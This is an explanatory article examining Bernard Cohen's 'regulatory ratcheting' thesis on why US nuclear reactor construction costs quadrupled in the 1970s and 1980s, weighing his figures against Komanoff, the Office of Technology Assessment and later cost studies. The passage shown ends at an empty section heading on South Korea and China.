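# Bernard Cohen's regulatory ratcheting thesis on nuclear costs and its use as a warning about AI regulation

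## American reactor costs and safety rules before 1990

The American physicist Bernard Cohen gave the name "regulatory ratcheting" to a regulator's practice of repeatedly tightening safety requirements and never relaxing them. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), he argued that ratcheting had quadrupled the cost of building a reactor in the United States and ended new orders. Writers on AI policy and in progress studies (a movement concerned with what speeds or holds back technological and economic progress) now retell the story, some as a warning against safety regulation of AI and others as evidence that a society can slow a technology down.

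### What a reactor costs

A nuclear plant is expensive to build, but its fuel is cheap. Construction makes up 60 to 80 per cent of the cost of nuclear electricity, while fuel can make up 70 per cent of the cost of electricity from a gas-fired plant, according to *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), an article from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. In *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty*, a report for Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment (1984) put fuel at about three-quarters of a cent per kilowatt-hour, and operation and maintenance at about the same. Capital charges ranged from one cent per kilowatt-hour at older reactors to ten cents or more at the most expensive new ones. On those figures, capital was about 40 per cent of the total cost at the older reactors and nearly 90 per cent at the most expensive new ones.

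The construction cost that a utility reports includes the overnight cost, which is what the plant would cost if the builder could finish it at once, plus inflation in labour and material prices during construction and interest on money borrowed before the plant earns anything. In the 1970s and early 1980s, inflation and interest added very large amounts. The Office of Technology Assessment gave an example with general inflation of 7 per cent, nuclear component prices rising two percentage points faster, and interest at 12 per cent. A plant with an overnight cost of $1 billion that took twelve years to build would have a reported cost of $3.33 billion, but in constant dollars the increase would be only 48 per cent. Building it in eight years would reduce the reported cost by a third and the constant-dollar cost by about 12 per cent.

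So delay explains far less of the real increase than the raw totals suggest. The energy consultant Charles Komanoff (1985), in *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject*, thought that even the interest saved by finishing sooner was mostly an illusion, since a plant that opens sooner also starts charging customers sooner. He calculated that, at 10 per cent interest, a $3 billion reactor today is no better for customers than a $3.3 billion reactor a year later.

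How much reactor costs rose depends on whether one counts inflation and interest. Komanoff calculated that reactors nearing completion in 1985 cost fifteen to twenty times as much as those of the early 1970s in the dollars of the day, and about six times as much after removing general inflation but keeping financing. The Office of Technology Assessment, working largely from his data, left out interest as well. In 1982 dollars, its typical plant cost $430 per kilowatt of capacity in 1971 and $1,020 in 1978, and the median for 32 plants still under construction at the time of its study was $1,725. The increase to be explained, with inflation and interest removed, is therefore fourfold in little more than a decade.

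### How a reactor got its licence

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A utility needed the AEC's approval twice. It first applied for a construction permit based on a preliminary design. The AEC's staff reviewed the design, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts, gave an opinion on it. From 1957 the law required the AEC to publish the committee's opinion and hold a public hearing. When the plant was nearly ready, the utility applied for an operating licence, and the AEC reviewed the plant again.

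The AEC could grant a construction permit while safety questions were still open. It did so in 1956 for an experimental reactor between Detroit and Toledo, although the advisory committee had found too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commissioners labeled the permit "conditional" and expected the company to supply the answers before it began operating, according to a short history of nuclear regulation by the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The two-step procedure let work start early but left the builder exposed to whatever regulators learned or decided during the years of construction.

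That exposure mattered little while orders were few. In 1963 General Electric offered a New Jersey utility a complete plant at Oyster Creek for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money, and Westinghouse followed with similar offers. The two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars, so those contract prices are too low a baseline for cost comparisons. But the offers attracted buyers, and utilities ordered four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Designs grew from 500 to 1,000 megawatts while operating experience was still limited to reactors of about 200 megawatts or less, a practice that engineers called design by extrapolation. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 per cent while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent, and the average review of a construction permit lengthened from a year to more than eighteen months.

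Size also changed the safety problem. Experts trusted a small reactor's containment building to hold even a melted core. In 1967 a task force told the AEC that a large reactor's containment might not, so public safety now depended on preventing a meltdown, and above all on the emergency system that floods the core with water. In tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, about 90 per cent of the emergency water escaped through the break that had caused the loss of coolant and never reached the core. The model core was nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power reactor, and differed from a real one in other ways, so the results proved little about actual plants. But the AEC had no better evidence to counter them, and for a time it withheld them even from its overseers in Congress.

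### From Calvert Cliffs to Three Mile Island

In July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled on the licensing of the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in Maryland. The Atomic Energy Commission had read its duties under the 1969 National Environmental Policy Act narrowly, leaving harms other than radiation, such as the discharge of heated water, largely to other agencies. The court ordered the commission to weigh those harms itself in every licensing case, and licensing slowed while the commission rewrote its procedures. The ruling set no safety standard. Its costs were those of environmental review, and an account that attributes all of the period's regulatory costs to safety rules misclassifies them.

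*Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes an alliance of electric utilities, the AEC and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional body that oversaw the AEC. Each had an interest in keeping things as they were. New citizens' organisations and ambitious politicians broke up the alliance in the 1970s. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. In January 1975 the NRC, which had no duty to see reactors built, took over regulation, and another agency took over research and development.

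Two months later a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, checking for air leaks with a candle, set fire to the seal around a bundle of cables. The fire disabled several safety systems at once because cables for equipment that the designers had counted as independent ran through the same space. The operators shut the reactors down safely. Costly new rules on fireproof construction and ventilation followed.

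In March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Little radiation got out, but the Office of Technology Assessment put the clean-up at $1 billion, of which insurance covered $300 million. The NRC imposed new requirements on operating plants and those under construction. Its chairman told the industry that safety had to replace cost as its first priority.

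The industry's decline began before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Cooper (2012) points out in *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics* that by 1978 utilities had cancelled more reactor capacity than they had completed. They placed their last reactor order of the period that same year.

### Komanoff's study

Komanoff, a critic of the industry, gave the most detailed contemporary account of the link between rules and costs in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), which IFP quotes at length. One of his indicators was the number of regulatory guides, the documents in which the AEC and NRC set out the design and construction practices they would accept. The number rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Professional engineering societies issued their own standards even faster, often in anticipation of the regulators. Builders strengthened structures, tied down pipes, moved back-up equipment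 away from the equipment it was to replace, and shielded both from fragments that a broken turbine might throw. Over the decade, he wrote, such changes roughly doubled the materials, equipment and labour used per unit of capacity and tripled the design engineering.

He took the doubling from the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade association, so the critic and the industry agreed on this point. A 1980 study from Oak Ridge, which IFP also cites, found that the quantities of most materials rose by only 25 to 50 per cent between the early 1970s and 1980. The labour figures are stronger evidence. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduced a series for typical plants in which manual labour rose from 3.5 hours per kilowatt for a plant begun in 1967 to 21.6 hours for plants due in 1982–85. Such figures are more useful than a count of guides, because the cost of complying with a guide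 can range from almost nothing to the cost of tearing out a wall.

New requirements arrived during construction, so crews had to tear out walls and other finished work, and one alteration forced others. Komanoff wrote that because of these changes, contractors could not agree on a fixed job at a fixed price and worked instead on contracts that reimbursed whatever they spent. At Diablo Canyon in California, there were thousands of conflicts such as a pipe and a bracket getting in each other's way. On an ordinary site, the crew would have moved one of them, but at Diablo Canyon they had to tag and record the conflict, refer it to an engineer, and wait days or weeks for an approved drawing.

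In his 1985 article, Komanoff named two root causes, both the safety requirements that grew and tightened during plant construction and the failure of managers to adapt to them. He also asked forecasters to separate the effect of stricter rules from the effect of changing them, a distinction he found missing from most discussions. Cohen called the second effect "regulatory turbulence."

Komanoff's account is close to Cohen's up to this point, but they disagree about whether the rules were needed. Komanoff says that regulators at first thought their standards were cautious and expected to relax some of them once reactors had performed well. Instead, fuel leaked, pipes cracked, valves and pumps failed, and one plant lost both its normal and emergency power in the same incident. Cooper, who quotes these passages at length, concludes that the rules came from real defects in the reactors and had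 little to do with excessive caution.

Regulators discovered other hazards when they examined particular sites. IFP reports that designers had not considered earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant at Bodega Bay, California, close to the San Andreas fault. Later analysis showed that severe earthquakes were possible across much more of the country than anyone had assumed. Tornado requirements similarly began with an application to build a plant where tornadoes were common. In both cases, regulators then applied what they had learned to other plants. These examples show that some of the rules had good reasons behind them, but not that each rule was worth its cost, which Komanoff's cost statistics do not test either.

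Komanoff also made a broader argument about the total risk from a growing industry. Suppose, for illustration, that each reactor has a one in ten thousand chance of a serious accident in any year. Ten reactors would then have one such accident every thousand years on average, and two hundred would have one every fifty. To keep the national accident rate steady during that growth, a regulator would have to make each reactor twenty times safer. The AEC reasoned this way in documents from the 1960s, and Komanoff thought the effort to contain total risk was the main cause of the rise in costs. On this reasoning, regulators deliberately tighten standards for as long as the industry grows. One can object that two hundred reactors also supply twenty times as much electricity as ten. A regulator who compared the cost of a rule with the harm it prevented at each plant would have no reason to tighten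 it just because there were more plants elsewhere.

Komanoff predicted that reactors finished in the mid to late 1980s would cost between 1.75 and 2.65 times as much to build as coal plants, and by his own tally in 1985 the ratio was between 2.0 and 2.5. The accuracy of his forecast does not establish why nuclear construction costs rose faster, however. In Phung and Komanoff's *Two views of the comparative escalation of nuclear and coal-fired power plant costs*, Phung doubted that the model accounted for enough of the political, regulatory and technical factors, while Komanoff defended his method and denied any bias against nuclear power.

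There were rival explanations for the rising costs at the time. Some people blamed public intervention in licensing. Linda Cohen (1979), in a Caltech thesis, describes the claim, then under debate, that such intervention unduly delayed both licensing and construction and so helped to raise costs. Komanoff agreed that it slowed licensing but found no relation between the length of licensing and a plant's cost. Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian, in a 1978 book that Cooper summarises, blamed the industry. Manufacturers had sold large reactors before building and testing prototypes, trusting that experience would bring costs down, and then had to correct their designs during construction. On that view, new safety rules often triggered expenses that the manufacturers' haste had already made likely.

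### The explanations current in 1984

The Office of Technology Assessment considered regulation a major factor in reactor costs. After new earthquake requirements in the late 1970s, builders replaced pipe supports costing a few hundred dollars with shock-absorbing restraints costing many thousands. Steel supports for a nuclear plant cost two to three times as much as supports of the same quality for other construction, which nuclear projects could use until 1975. Quality-control procedures accounted for virtually all of the difference. The office had no comprehensive study of quality control to draw on and offered the steel only as an example.

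The same report contains strong evidence that regulation was not the only cause of high costs. Duke Power was building its McGuire plant in North Carolina for $840 per kilowatt while the Long Island Lighting Company's Shoreham plant was heading for $3,500, under the same federal regulator. Geography explained some of the gap, since plants in the Northeast cost 30 to 40 per cent more, mainly because of wages and short building seasons. Experience also helped, as each site a utility had already developed cut the cost of the next by 8 to 10 per cent. A few companies had also learned to finish the engineering before they started building and to keep crews from standing idle.

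Comparing similar plants built by the same company comes closer to isolating the effect of the rules on cost. Florida Power & Light meant its second St. Lucie reactor to match its first except for regulatory changes and some improvements in management, and the second cost about 50 per cent more in real terms. Commonwealth Edison's two Byron reactors were costing about 90 per cent more than the similar pair it had built at Zion a decade earlier. Both increases were large but well short of fourfold. However, the first St. Lucie reactor dates from 1976 and already met many of the decade's new requirements, so the St. Lucie comparison misses part of their effect.

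Construction times suggest that changes to the rules did more harm than their strictness. Reactors with permits from 1966 to 1971 took 60 to 80 months to build, and those with permits from 1971 to 1974 averaged 120 months. Reactors with permits from 1975 to 1977 averaged about 100 months, though the rules had not loosened. Their builders knew more of the requirements at the outset and could plan for them. This last group was small, and the office warned that its shorter average might be an anomaly.

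Growth in electricity use also slowed, from 7.1 per cent a year between 1960 and 1972 to 2.6 per cent between 1973 and 1982. Utilities had planned for the earlier rate to continue. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, an American Nuclear Society article, reproduces a report that dates the change to 1974, when customers cut back, inflation made it hard for utilities to raise capital, and companies began postponing new plants, particularly nuclear ones. By 1982 the industry had a third more capacity than it needed at peak hours. Between 1972 and 1983 utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors, over twice the number of coal units they cancelled. Slow demand can explain why they needed fewer plants of any kind, but their preference for coal among the plants they kept had more to do with cost. By the office's broadest comparison, the real cost of a reactor had risen more than fivefold,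 and that of a coal plant about threefold.

For a utility, not knowing a reactor's final price was as dangerous as the price itself. A 1983 passage in the National Academies' *Nuclear Power* (1992) describes a company deciding whether to order a reactor that could not produce power before 1995. The company had to ask whether a future president, legislature or commission might turn against nuclear power, whether another accident like Three Mile Island might happen, and whether something beyond its control might double the cost of the plant after it had already spent two or three billion dollars.

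## Cohen's argument in The Nuclear Energy Option

Bernard Cohen (1924–2012) published *The Nuclear Energy Option* in 1990, when no American utility had ordered a reactor for twelve years. He had taught physics at the University of Pittsburgh since 1958, and in 1981 the American Physical Society gave him its Bonner Prize for nuclear physics. He had also campaigned for nuclear power since the 1970s, at one time giving about forty public lectures a year. When the consumer advocate Ralph Nader called plutonium the most toxic substance known, Cohen offered to eat as much plutonium oxide on camera as Nader would eat caffeine, but Nader did not accept.

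Cohen rejected the linear no-threshold model, the standard assumption in radiation protection that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that even the smallest dose carries some risk. He compared average radon levels in homes with lung cancer rates, county by county, and found less cancer where there was more radon. Critics replied that people also smoked less in high-radon counties, and the World Health Organization's cancer agency concluded that his analyses could be rejected. But Cohen had used the linear model to calculate his comparisons of nuclear power with everyday dangers, as he pointed out in a 2003 essay for Hoover Press, so they do not depend on that dispute.

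Cohen wrote the book for general readers, and Publishers Weekly called its risk analyses accessible and scientifically sound. The ratcheting argument takes up one chapter, the ninth, *Costs of nuclear power plants*.

### The increase he set out to explain

Large plants finished in the early 1970s typically cost $170 million. Plants of the same size finished in 1983 cost $1.7 billion on average, and a few finished later in the decade cost as much as $5 billion. Consumer prices rose 2.2-fold between 1973 and 1983, so real costs rose about 4.5-fold over those ten years.

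Cohen answered opponents of nuclear power who blamed bungling managers by saying that the same companies had built quickly and cheaply a decade earlier. Northeast Utilities finished its first Millstone reactor in 1971 for $153 per kilowatt and its third in 1986 for $3,326. Duke Power, reputed to be one of the most efficient nuclear utilities, finished its Oconee plants in 1973–74 for $181 and its Catawba plants in 1985–87 for $1,703.

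Duke is the better example because manufacturers had sold some of the plants that opened around 1970 at a loss. Corrected with Cohen's own inflation figures, Duke's costs still rose nearly fourfold from 1973–74. Cohen's answer refutes the claim that the whole industry was incompetent, but it doesn't settle whether managers who coped with the simpler plants of 1970 were able to handle later ones. Komanoff attributed the real increase to greater complexity and scope and to closer regulatory surveillance.

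Cohen took his cost breakdown from the Energy Economic Data Base (EEDB), which the engineering firm United Engineers and Constructors produced for the Department of Energy. The firm estimated the overnight cost of a model 1,000-megawatt plant at current labour and material prices. The models included a median-experience plant, based on the typical costs of projects then under way, and a best-experience plant, based on a small group of the cheapest projects.

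The reactor, steam generators and pumps made up only 7.4 per cent of the overnight cost, and the turbine and generator another 5 per cent. Most of the increase was in labour. At the median-experience plant, labour cost substantially less than materials in 1976 and more than twice as much by 1988. Engineers, supervisors and other professionals accounted for 38 per cent of the labour bill in 1978 and 52 per cent in 1987.

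### How he reached a factor of four

Cohen's argument begins with Americans' growing worry about reactor safety in the early 1970s. Regulators responded in what he considered the only way open to them, by asking for more safety equipment. He compared the process to a ratchet wrench, which moves back and forth but only tightens the bolt. He wrote that regulators had based some early requirements on very little experience and did not withdraw them when later experience showed they were stricter than necessary. The NRC did weigh costs against benefits, but its staff privately conceded that their cost estimates were crude and usually too low.

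The tighter rules raised costs because plants needed more material and took longer to complete. One study that Cohen cites found that between the early and late 1970s the rules increased the steel in a plant of given output by 41 per cent, the concrete by 27 per cent, the length of piping by 50 per cent and that of electrical cable by 36 per cent. The period from the start of a project to ground-breaking, which covered design, safety and environmental analysis, staff review and public hearings, grew from 16 months in 1967 to 54 months in 1980. The period from ground-breaking to testing grew from 42 months to 70.

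Between 1971 and 1980, the EEDB cost roughly doubled after correction for inflation, and the length of a project grew from 7 years to 12, which roughly doubled the final cost again. Cohen concluded that ratcheting had quadrupled the cost of a plant "quite aside from the effects of inflation."

Cohen's own figures show that the doubling he attributes to delay is too large. He combines inflation and interest during construction into a single multiplier on the overnight cost. The multiplier depends on the length of the project and on inflation and interest rates, all of which changed during the 1970s. The last column of the table is a rough calculation, which Cohen did not make, of the effect of stretching a project from 7 years to 12 while rates stay the same. It assumes that the multiplier grows by a constant percentage for each year of the project.

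| Start of project | Length in years | Inflation | Cohen's multiplier | Effect of going from 7 to 12 years at these rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 5.5 | 4% | 1.17 | 1.2 |
| 1973 | 8 | 4% | 1.45 | 1.3 |
| 1975–78 | 10 | 7% | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 1980 | 12 | 12% | 3.2 | 1.6 |

At 1973 rates, a multiplier of 1.45 over eight years means growth of 4.8 per cent a year, so five more years raise the cost by a factor of 1.26. Even at the much higher rates of 1980, the factor is only 1.6. Cohen's factor of two seems to come from the whole change in the multiplier, from about 1.4 for a seven-year project in the early 1970s to 3.2 for a twelve-year project in 1980. Much of that change came from the rise in inflation from 4 to 12 per cent, which reactor safety rules did not cause. With rates held constant, the total cost rises by a factor of about 2.5 to 3.2.

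The effect of the longer schedule on cost is even smaller in constant dollars. More than half of the time added between 1967 and 1980 came before ground-breaking, when a utility has spent little and owes little interest. If the longer schedule added, say, 15 per cent to the real cost of a plant, Cohen's factor of four would fall to about 2.3, with most of the increase coming from the overnight cost.

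The 1980 figure is also an estimate for a hypothetical plant, since the last order of the period came in 1978, and it dates from when inflation was at its worst. The real 4.5-fold increase in the cost of finished plants is therefore better supported than Cohen's division of it into two doublings.

Cohen attributes the entire doubling of the overnight cost to regulation. The quantities of steel, concrete, pipe and cable rose by 27 to 50 per cent, so labour must account for much of the remaining cost increase. He acknowledges that stricter requirements did not directly cause all of the growth in labour costs, and he attributes the rest to the way the rules changed during construction.

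### Regulatory turbulence

Cohen called the effects of such changes "regulatory turbulence," and he thought they did far more damage than stricter rules for plants still being designed. Crews had to fit new equipment into buildings whose walls were already standing, sometimes chipping out concrete. To protect themselves, some builders added features that they expected regulators to require, but regulators never did.

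Crews at plants such as Diablo Canyon could also no longer solve small problems on the spot. Before a supervisor could move a pipe a few inches, engineers at the home office had to check the effect on vibration and earthquake resistance while pipefitters and welders waited. When an inspector needed extra time on one job, another crew had to wait, so it sometimes saved money to hire spare inspectors who were idle most of the time.

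Delay typically cost more than a million dollars a day, so waste was often cheaper than falling behind schedule. Builders paid for overtime and went to almost any expense to avoid strikes. On Long Island, a manufacturer delivered a load of pipe in the wrong size, and the builder machined it on site at great cost because sending it back would have taken too long. When spending far exceeded the financial plan, some utilities slowed or suspended work until they could raise more money, which raised the final cost further.

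Cohen also included delays caused by "intervenors," the groups that opposed a plant in licensing hearings. At Shoreham on Long Island, they delayed the construction permit for three years. By his account, they read newspaper articles aloud for days, cross-examined witnesses on irrelevant matters and put forward an impostor who claimed to have a doctorate and a medical degree. A longer delay followed once the plant was complete. The NRC required evacuation exercises involving the local police and other authorities, but Suffolk County refused to take part. Years later, the commission ruled that the authorities would surely cooperate in a real accident and granted the operating licence. By then, New York State had offered to buy the plant for one dollar and dismantle it.

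Seabrook in New Hampshire had a similar history. Opponents delayed it for two years over the warm water it would discharge into the Atlantic, and the utility eventually built a pipe to release the water more than two miles offshore. The finished plant's emergency planning zone reached into Massachusetts, whose governor, Michael Dukakis, refused to cooperate in emergency exercises. His refusal added about a billion dollars to the plant's cost and delayed it about three more years, until the NRC ruled in early 1990 that it could run without his cooperation.

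These two cases fit Cohen's definition of turbulence poorly. The warm-water dispute was about marine life, and the three-year delay at Shoreham came from how hearings were conducted. The longest delays did involve a safety requirement, but they arose because a county and a state used it as a veto. A utility could have faced the same refusal even if the emergency planning rule had not changed for decades. Cohen nevertheless wrote that nearly all the reasons for cost overruns, apart from unexpectedly high inflation, were closely linked to ratcheting and turbulence. That can be true only if "regulation" covers local politics, environmental law and the conduct of hearings as well as safety rules.

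### Different costs under the same rules

Cohen's figures also allow a comparison of builders who worked under the same federal regulator. Between 1976 and 1988 the EEDB cost of a median-experience plant grew by 13.6 per cent a year, that of a best-experience plant by 8.4 per cent and that of a coal plant by 7.7 per cent, while general inflation was 5.7 per cent. By a rough calculation that is not in the book, the median-experience plant became about 2.4 times as expensive after inflation over the twelve years, the best-experience plant 1.35 times and the coal plant 1.25 times.

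Cohen gives the 8.4 per cent figure while discussing those twelve years and names no separate period for it. His other numbers support reading it as a rate for the same years. His cost shares and labour figures for 1987 imply that the median-experience plant cost about 1.6 times as much as the best-experience one. That is almost exactly the ratio that would result if two plants had cost the same in 1976 and their costs had then grown at 13.6 and 8.4 per cent a year until 1987.

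Both kinds of plant bought the same materials from the same suppliers at the same prices. The difference was in labour, as Cohen's 1987 breakdown shows in dollars per kilowatt:

| Type of labour | Median-experience reactor | Best-experience reactor | Coal plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural, mechanical and electrical trades | 440 | 240 | 310 |
| Engineering | 410 | 170 | 56 |
| Field supervision | 320 | 65 | 50 |
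| Other professional work | 58 | 27 | 6 |
| Construction services | 170 | 86 | 38 |
| Insurance and taxes | 115 | 65 | 65 |
| Total | 1,520 | 660 | 520 |

The best-experience reactor cost less in building-trades labour than a coal plant, and its total labour cost was only about a quarter higher. Engineering and field supervision made up more than half of the gap between the two reactors. IFP cites later work on plants of the same period that also attributes most of the cost increase, 72 per cent, to indirect costs such as engineering and management.

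The two reactors' costs diverged too far for the rules alone to explain. The Office of Technology Assessment had seen the same contrast among actual projects. Washington State's public power consortium had suspended a reactor that was 60 per cent complete after spending $2.1 billion on it, while other nuclear plants were producing reliable, cheap electricity.

The factor of 1.35 still does not isolate the cost of the rules. The best-experience projects were selected because they were cheap, so they include some that were lucky in their site, workforce or timing. The comparison also starts in 1976, when the cost of both plants already included much of the decade's regulatory tightening. Coal plants are an imperfect comparison because they also had to meet new pollution rules.

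Cohen anticipated the objection and attributed the differences in cost between plants to regulatory turbulence, which affected some projects more than others. Almost every American reactor had its own design, and those with small containment buildings had less room for the equipment that new rules required. Some builders kept in close touch with the NRC and could see changes coming, while others waited for the announcement. Some had to deal with intervenors or ran short of cash. Plants close to completion at the time of the Three Mile Island accident lost up to two years while the commission decided how to respond. But Cohen wrote that perhaps the most important cause was the "human factor." Some supervisors treated the changing rules as an interesting challenge and found ingenious ways to meet them, while others spent lavishly, made expensive mistakes or were so overwhelmed by procedures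 that they became ineffective.

This account is plausible, and it is compatible with his opening argument about competence, because managers can differ greatly in how well they handle a disruption that regulators caused. Without the disruption, the weaker ones might have done well enough. But the account shifts his thesis from how strict the rules were toward whether they changed during construction. By 1988 the gap in cost between typical and best practice, about 1.75-fold, was larger than the total real increase at the best-experience plant since 1976. A regulator could have avoided much of the cost by leaving the rules alone once construction had begun, however strict they were. Cohen's remedy is consistent with this. He did not expect anyone to reverse the ratchet, and he put his hopes in new reactor designs that would go well beyond the existing safety goals, since builders can meet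 requirements fairly easily if they know them from the start.

### Whether the rules were needed

The cost evidence does not show whether the rules made reactors safer. Cohen argued separately that they were a political response to public fear, with no scientific justification. He had less evidence for this, and he was less sure of it than his conclusion suggests. Engineers and builders often told him in private that the added requirements had not improved safety at all, because more pipes mean more places for a break and more wiring means more chances of a wrong connection. He replied that each measure probably corrected the fault it addressed, and that it was hard to tell which effect was larger. He also wrote that he could not judge whether all of the inspection and quality-control procedures were justified.

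Cohen relied partly on the regulators' earlier opinion. Those who licensed plants between 1967 and 1973 considered them safe enough, as did most scientists who knew the subject. Apart from the lessons of Three Mile Island, which added only a few per cent to costs, he knew of no later technical finding that called for more spending. But the same regulators had received the 1967 task force's warning about containment, and even before Three Mile Island, the 1975 Browns Ferry fire had provided new technical information by exposing the plant's shared cable routes.

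Emergency cooling is a better example for Cohen. In the Hoover essay he describes the Idaho tests of 1970–71 as very crude. Regulators changed operating procedures and began a research programme costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Its results grew steadily more reassuring after 1973, and tests in 1979 showed that the system worked better than its designers had expected. Research also found that radioactive iodine behaves much more favourably in water than experts had assumed, which reduces the likely harm from an accident. Cohen argued that if regulators had been following the evidence, they would have relaxed some requirements at this point. His argument is persuasive for the years after 1979, but during most of the 1970s the cooling question was still open and caution was reasonable. Cohen also does not name a cooling requirement that the NRC should have withdrawn.

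Cohen treated the fact that rules only tightened as a sign of politics in itself, because he expected new information to loosen some rules and tighten others. But operating experience with a young technology may mostly reveal problems at first. The changes also did not run in one direction quite as uniformly as he claimed. At both Shoreham and Seabrook, the NRC eventually dropped its demand for local cooperation.

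To show where the political pressure came from, Cohen counted entries in the *New York Times* index for 1974 to 1978. He found about 120 a year on motor accidents, which killed 50,000 Americans annually, 50 on industrial accidents, which killed 12,000, and 200 on radiation accidents, which killed nobody in that period. College students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the greatest threat to their lives, ahead of smoking. These figures are good evidence that public fear was out of proportion, but they do not connect that fear to any particular rule. Cohen also cites polls in which 65 to 75 per cent of Americans favoured nuclear power, so the pressure on regulators may have come from a well-organised minority.

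Cohen's strongest support for calling the rules excessive comes from his comparisons of risk. In the book he estimated that smoking shortens a life by 2,300 days on average and living near a reactor by less than half a day. He put the cost of saving one life through further reactor safety at $2.5 billion, and argued that the same money could save many thousands of people if spent on reducing radon in homes. Low risk at a reactor does not by itself show that its safety rules were unnecessary, because the rules may be what made the risk low. But Cohen could also cite a 1975 government study, completed before much of the tightening, which estimated one meltdown in every 20,000 years of plant operation, with an average of about 400 deaths per meltdown. That is 0.02 deaths per plant per year, compared with about 25 from the air pollution of a coal plant.

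If those estimates are roughly right, people died whenever a utility built a coal plant instead of a reactor, and a rule that made reactors unaffordable could do more harm than the accidents it prevented would have. The estimates depend on accident probabilities that nobody could check against long experience. Four years after the study, part of the core at Three Mile Island melted, although the containment kept in nearly all the radioactivity. An average cost per life saved also can't be used to judge individual rules, and Cohen did not try to separate the effective ones from the rest. A few, such as the separation of safety cables after Browns Ferry, may have prevented most of the danger while others did almost nothing.

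## What later cost studies found, 2007 to 2026

Cohen worked from estimates for model plants and a few real ones. Later researchers collected cost records for whole national fleets, so they could see when costs rose and whether they rose everywhere.

### When costs rose

Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman (2007) calculated the cost of electricity from American reactors plant by plant, and found that construction costs were rising before the Three Mile Island accident as well as after it. Arnulf Grubler (2010) found that costs also rose in France, even though a single national utility ran the programme there. He called this "negative learning by doing" and thought the technology was largely the cause, because each generation of reactors was bigger and more complex, with more back-up safety systems.

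Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) thought two countries were too few to support that conclusion. Their data cover 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all those built worldwide. The Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear power and where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, summarises the data in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. Costs rose far more steeply in the United States than elsewhere. American reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident and opened later had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier reactors, and took 2.2 times as long to build.

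Cohen, by contrast, wrote that the accident's lessons added only a few per cent to costs. But he was counting the changes engineers made in response to those lessons, while the factor of 2.8 compares two generations of reactors. The rule changes of the mid-1970s, the utilities' shortage of cash and the slump in demand also affected the later generation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that construction costs had already risen 190 per cent across the 48 reactors that builders began after 1966 and finished before the accident. If that rise was steady, the last of those reactors cost about 1.7 times as much as the middle one. By this rough calculation, which is not in the 2016 paper, reactors caught by the accident cost about 1.6 times as much as the last of the earlier group, still much more than a few per cent. Cohen would probably have attributed most of the difference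 to turbulence, since he knew that plants close to completion had lost up to two years.

Some builders caught by the accident did well all the same. Florida Power & Light finished its second St. Lucie reactor in six years for about $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. The most expensive plants of the group came to nearly $11,000, according to Roger Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*

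The earlier researchers, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), objected to the new study in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*. They argued that overnight costs, which exclude the interest that builds up on a slow project, hide much of the financial damage. They agreed that the accident had raised costs, partly through new rules, but pointed out that 40 per cent of utilities' cancellations came before it. Interest matters more to an investor than to someone estimating what the rules cost, since safety regulators did not set the interest rates of the period.

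In the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* (2024), Nordhaus re-examined the same data and argued that regulation had ratcheted up in two steps rather than steadily. The first step followed the Calvert Cliffs ruling of 1971, which he wrongly attributes to the Supreme Court. Reactors finished under the AEC's revised rules cost about 25 per cent more on average and took over two years longer. The second followed Three Mile Island, when the NRC added hundreds of requirements, from containment to fire protection.

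The dates fit, but a step of 25 per cent is small compared with a rise of 190 per cent among reactors finished before the accident. Costs also rose from year to year, whether because of the accumulating rules that Cohen and Komanoff described or the growing complexity that Grubler blamed. Part of the 25 per cent also had nothing to do with reactor safety, because Calvert Cliffs was a ruling about environmental review.

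### Standard designs

Nordhaus was answering journalists who blamed high American costs on the lack of a standard reactor. The experts they quoted included Nordhaus's co-author Lovering, who considered standard designs and building practices more important than regulatory reform.

The case for standardisation is that American utilities bought reactors from four competing manufacturers and had most plants designed to order, so a crew that solved a problem on one site had little to pass on to the next. Michel Berthélemy and Lina Escobar-Rangel (2015) supported this argument with data from the United States and France, finding that costs fell when the same firm built the same model again and that design innovation raised them.

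Nordhaus accepts that the variety of designs played some part, but he replies that most American reactors were versions of two basic designs, one from Westinghouse and one from General Electric. Britain and France built in series, but their costs still rose. South Korea built nine imported reactors of three different designs before it settled on its own, and the nine cost about as much as many of the standard ones that followed. His best example is the EPR, France's newest reactor, which has two containment structures and four independent back-up cooling systems. He estimates that it needs about twice as much steel and cement per megawatt as any earlier commercial reactor. A builder could repeat that design many times without getting back to the old price, because the safety features are part of the structure.

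His emphasis has shifted. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, written when the 2016 study came out, he argued that costs fall and stabilise when a country builds several plants to one design under sensible rules and institutions.

The two explanations are also harder to separate than either side acknowledges. When a regulator changes a rule partway through a series of plants, the later plants differ from the earlier ones. Differences between plants also mean that engineers have to work out a separate response to each new rule at each site. Some of the saving that a statistical study attributes to standard designs may therefore come from stable regulation.

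### South Korea and China

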